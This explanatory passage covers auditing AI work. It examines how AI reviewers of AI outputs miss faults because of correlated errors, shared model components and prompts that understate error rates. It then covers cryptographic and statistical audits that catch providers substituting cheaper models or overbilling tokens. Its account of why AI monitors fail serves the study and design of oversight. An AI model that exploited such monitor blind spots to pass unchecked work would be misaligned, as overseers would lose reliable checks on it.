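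The amount of checking also depended on what the prompt said about the error rate. When 30 per cent of the drafts were bad but the prompt said 3 per cent, the model made about seven fewer lookups per review. It fixed the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so its extra misses came from checking less. A company that tells its reviewer that errors are rare may stop finding them, and then take the clean results as confirmation. It can avoid this by specifying which checks to make instead of letting the reviewer decide whether they are worthwhile.

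Even a free reviewer can do harm if it rejects too much good work. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), weaker models reviewed code changes by stronger ones, with help from automatic checks. On a set of 121 cases, this system caught 76 per cent of the bad changes but rejected 66 per cent of the good ones. Suppose the principal in the running example used a free reviewer with these rates and discarded everything it rejected. Catching bad outputs would raise her payoff by 0.1 × 0.76 × 50 = 3.8 per task, but losing good ones would lower it by 0.9 × 0.66 × 10 = 5.9. Her payoff would fall from 4 to about 1.9.

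She could ask a person to recheck the rejected outputs, but two thirds of all outputs would be rejected, and only 11 per cent of those would be bad. The study recommends using part of the review budget for targeted checks, such as a test that fails because of the change. Only cases these checks leave unresolved should go to the AI reviewer, which must be free to answer that it is uncertain.

### Why a second AI opinion adds less than it seems

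Adding more AI reviewers helps if they miss different faults. If two reviewers each miss a share m of faults, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the chance that both miss a fault is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each reviewer misses 40 per cent of faults (m = 40 per cent), two reviewers whose misses are independent will both miss 16 per cent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they will both miss 28 per cent, and at a correlation of 1 the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

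Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for ten AI judges and found an average of 0.21. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of information as n correlated ones:

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ten judges with a correlation (ρ) of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges can never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 4.8. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the formula to auditors built on the same model and point out that, at a correlation of 0.5, any number of them is worth no more than two independent auditors.

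A second reviewer bought from another company may still make the same errors as the first. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more strongly related among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models built specifically for making decisions made many of the same errors. This may be partly because some cases are hard for any reviewer.

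*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an AI judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the same provider or family. A company that uses one provider's models for both writing and reviewing should therefore expect the reviews to be too favourable.

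A second review by the same model still has some value. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared repeated code reviews and found that two reviews by the same model shared 52.2 per cent of their combined distinct findings. If both reviews contain the same number of findings, the second adds about 31 per cent to the first one's list. Some of these additions may be false alarms, so the company would need to verify them before counting them as faults.

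Ghanem and Al-Bander also model the faults that an auditor misses because of a component it shares with the system it audits. If 30 per cent of faults are of this kind, at least 30 per cent will escape however many auditors with the same component are added. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect, but this figure is illustrative because it depends on values they assumed.

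The most useful safeguard is a random human check of the outputs that the AI reviewer has passed. It shows how many faults get through, regardless of why the AI reviewer missed them. If a person checks 200 approved outputs and finds nothing wrong, the fault rate among approved outputs is probably below 1.5 per cent. A human reviewer may miss the hardest faults too, but is less likely than the AI reviewer to miss one because of a quirk in the model that wrote the output.

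### Auditing the company that provides the model

Most users access a model through its provider's computers. They pay for a named model but cannot see which model produced the answer. The provider could save money by running a cheaper model on some requests, or earn more by overstating how much text the model processed. The agent here is the provider, and because it is a firm, it can pay a fine and loses income if its customers leave.

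*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that checks a few requests thoroughly. The provider first publishes a digital fingerprint of the model it claims to run. For each answer, it keeps a record of its calculations and sends the user a fingerprint of that record, so it can't change the record later. The auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and reveals the audit only after the answers arrive. The provider must then prove how far its calculations were from those of the claimed model. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers, but a cheaper model produces many large ones.

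Because the provider can't recognise an audit before it answers, it has no safe requests on which to cheat. It also has to cheat on a substantial share of requests to save much money. Suppose it cheats on 10 per cent of them and an audit exposes only 1 per cent of the cheating. Each audited request then has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the provider. If honest answers never fail, the number of audits needed for a 95 per cent chance of catching it is

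ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 0.001),

or about 3,000. A large provider may answer billions of requests a day, so this is a tiny share, although each proof takes hundreds of times as long as the original answer.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the audit caught at least 42 per cent of answers from a smaller substitute model. At that rate, about 70 audits would be enough. The audit detected lower-precision arithmetic, which also saves money, at rates of only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent.

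To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues would allow three failures in each day's 3,000 audits. This lowers the chance of catching the cheating provider in the first example to about 35 per cent a day, but catching it would still take about three days on average. A provider with a valuable contract has little reason to take that risk. The researchers tested open models that they ran themselves, so the results do not show whether any commercial provider cheats. The method also needs the provider's cooperation, which customers may have to demand in the contract.

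Customers can run a weaker test using only the text they receive. *API-TAIL* (2026) compares the answers with those the claimed model would probably give. Across 26 honest services, the test's false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent. When a provider substituted another model on 10 per cent of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

At those rates, a customer should not drop a provider after one failed test. If 5 in 100 providers cheated, the test would flag three or four of them and up to six or seven of the 95 honest ones. It would make more sense to repeat the test on new requests, or to ask the provider for the kind of proof Guo and colleagues describe.

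*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited "shadow" services, which offer access to well-known models outside the official channels, and found that model substitution was widespread. One service sold what it called GPT-5, but its answers matched the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a much cheaper model. These sellers may care less about their reputation than established providers do, so the result is weak evidence about the official services.

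### Checking the bill

Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a word or part of one. The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways, so a provider can overcharge without changing the answer. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) gives an example in which the model writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens and the provider bills for seven by splitting "Morocco" into smaller pieces.

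Their auditor knows the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token, and uses them to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need for a given text. The excess E is the number on the bill minus this estimate. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λE,

where λ is a small positive number that keeps the score from turning negative. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 per cent. If the provider overcharges, the score tends to grow, and the auditor flags the provider once it passes 20.

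With λ at 0.07, an excess of exactly one token per answer would take the score past 20 after 45 answers, and an excess of three would take it there after 16. Real answers vary, so detection can take longer. In the experiments, the test flagged the simulated dishonest providers within about 70 answers and flagged none of the honest ones in 150 audits of each.

The auditor can check the score after every answer without raising the 5 per cent limit on false accusations, so the audit ends quickly when the overcharge is large. An ordinary fixed-sample test would lose its guarantee if the auditor kept checking and stopped at the first bad result. The auditor can also use bills that customers saved earlier, so a provider can't avoid detection by becoming honest when the audit begins.

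The main obstacle is access to the model's probabilities. Anyone can obtain them for an openly available model, but the owner of a private model would have to share them with an auditor, perhaps because a regulator required it. The method also assumes that customers can see all the text they are billed for. Guo and colleagues point out that some providers also charge for hidden reasoning tokens, which the customer can't count.
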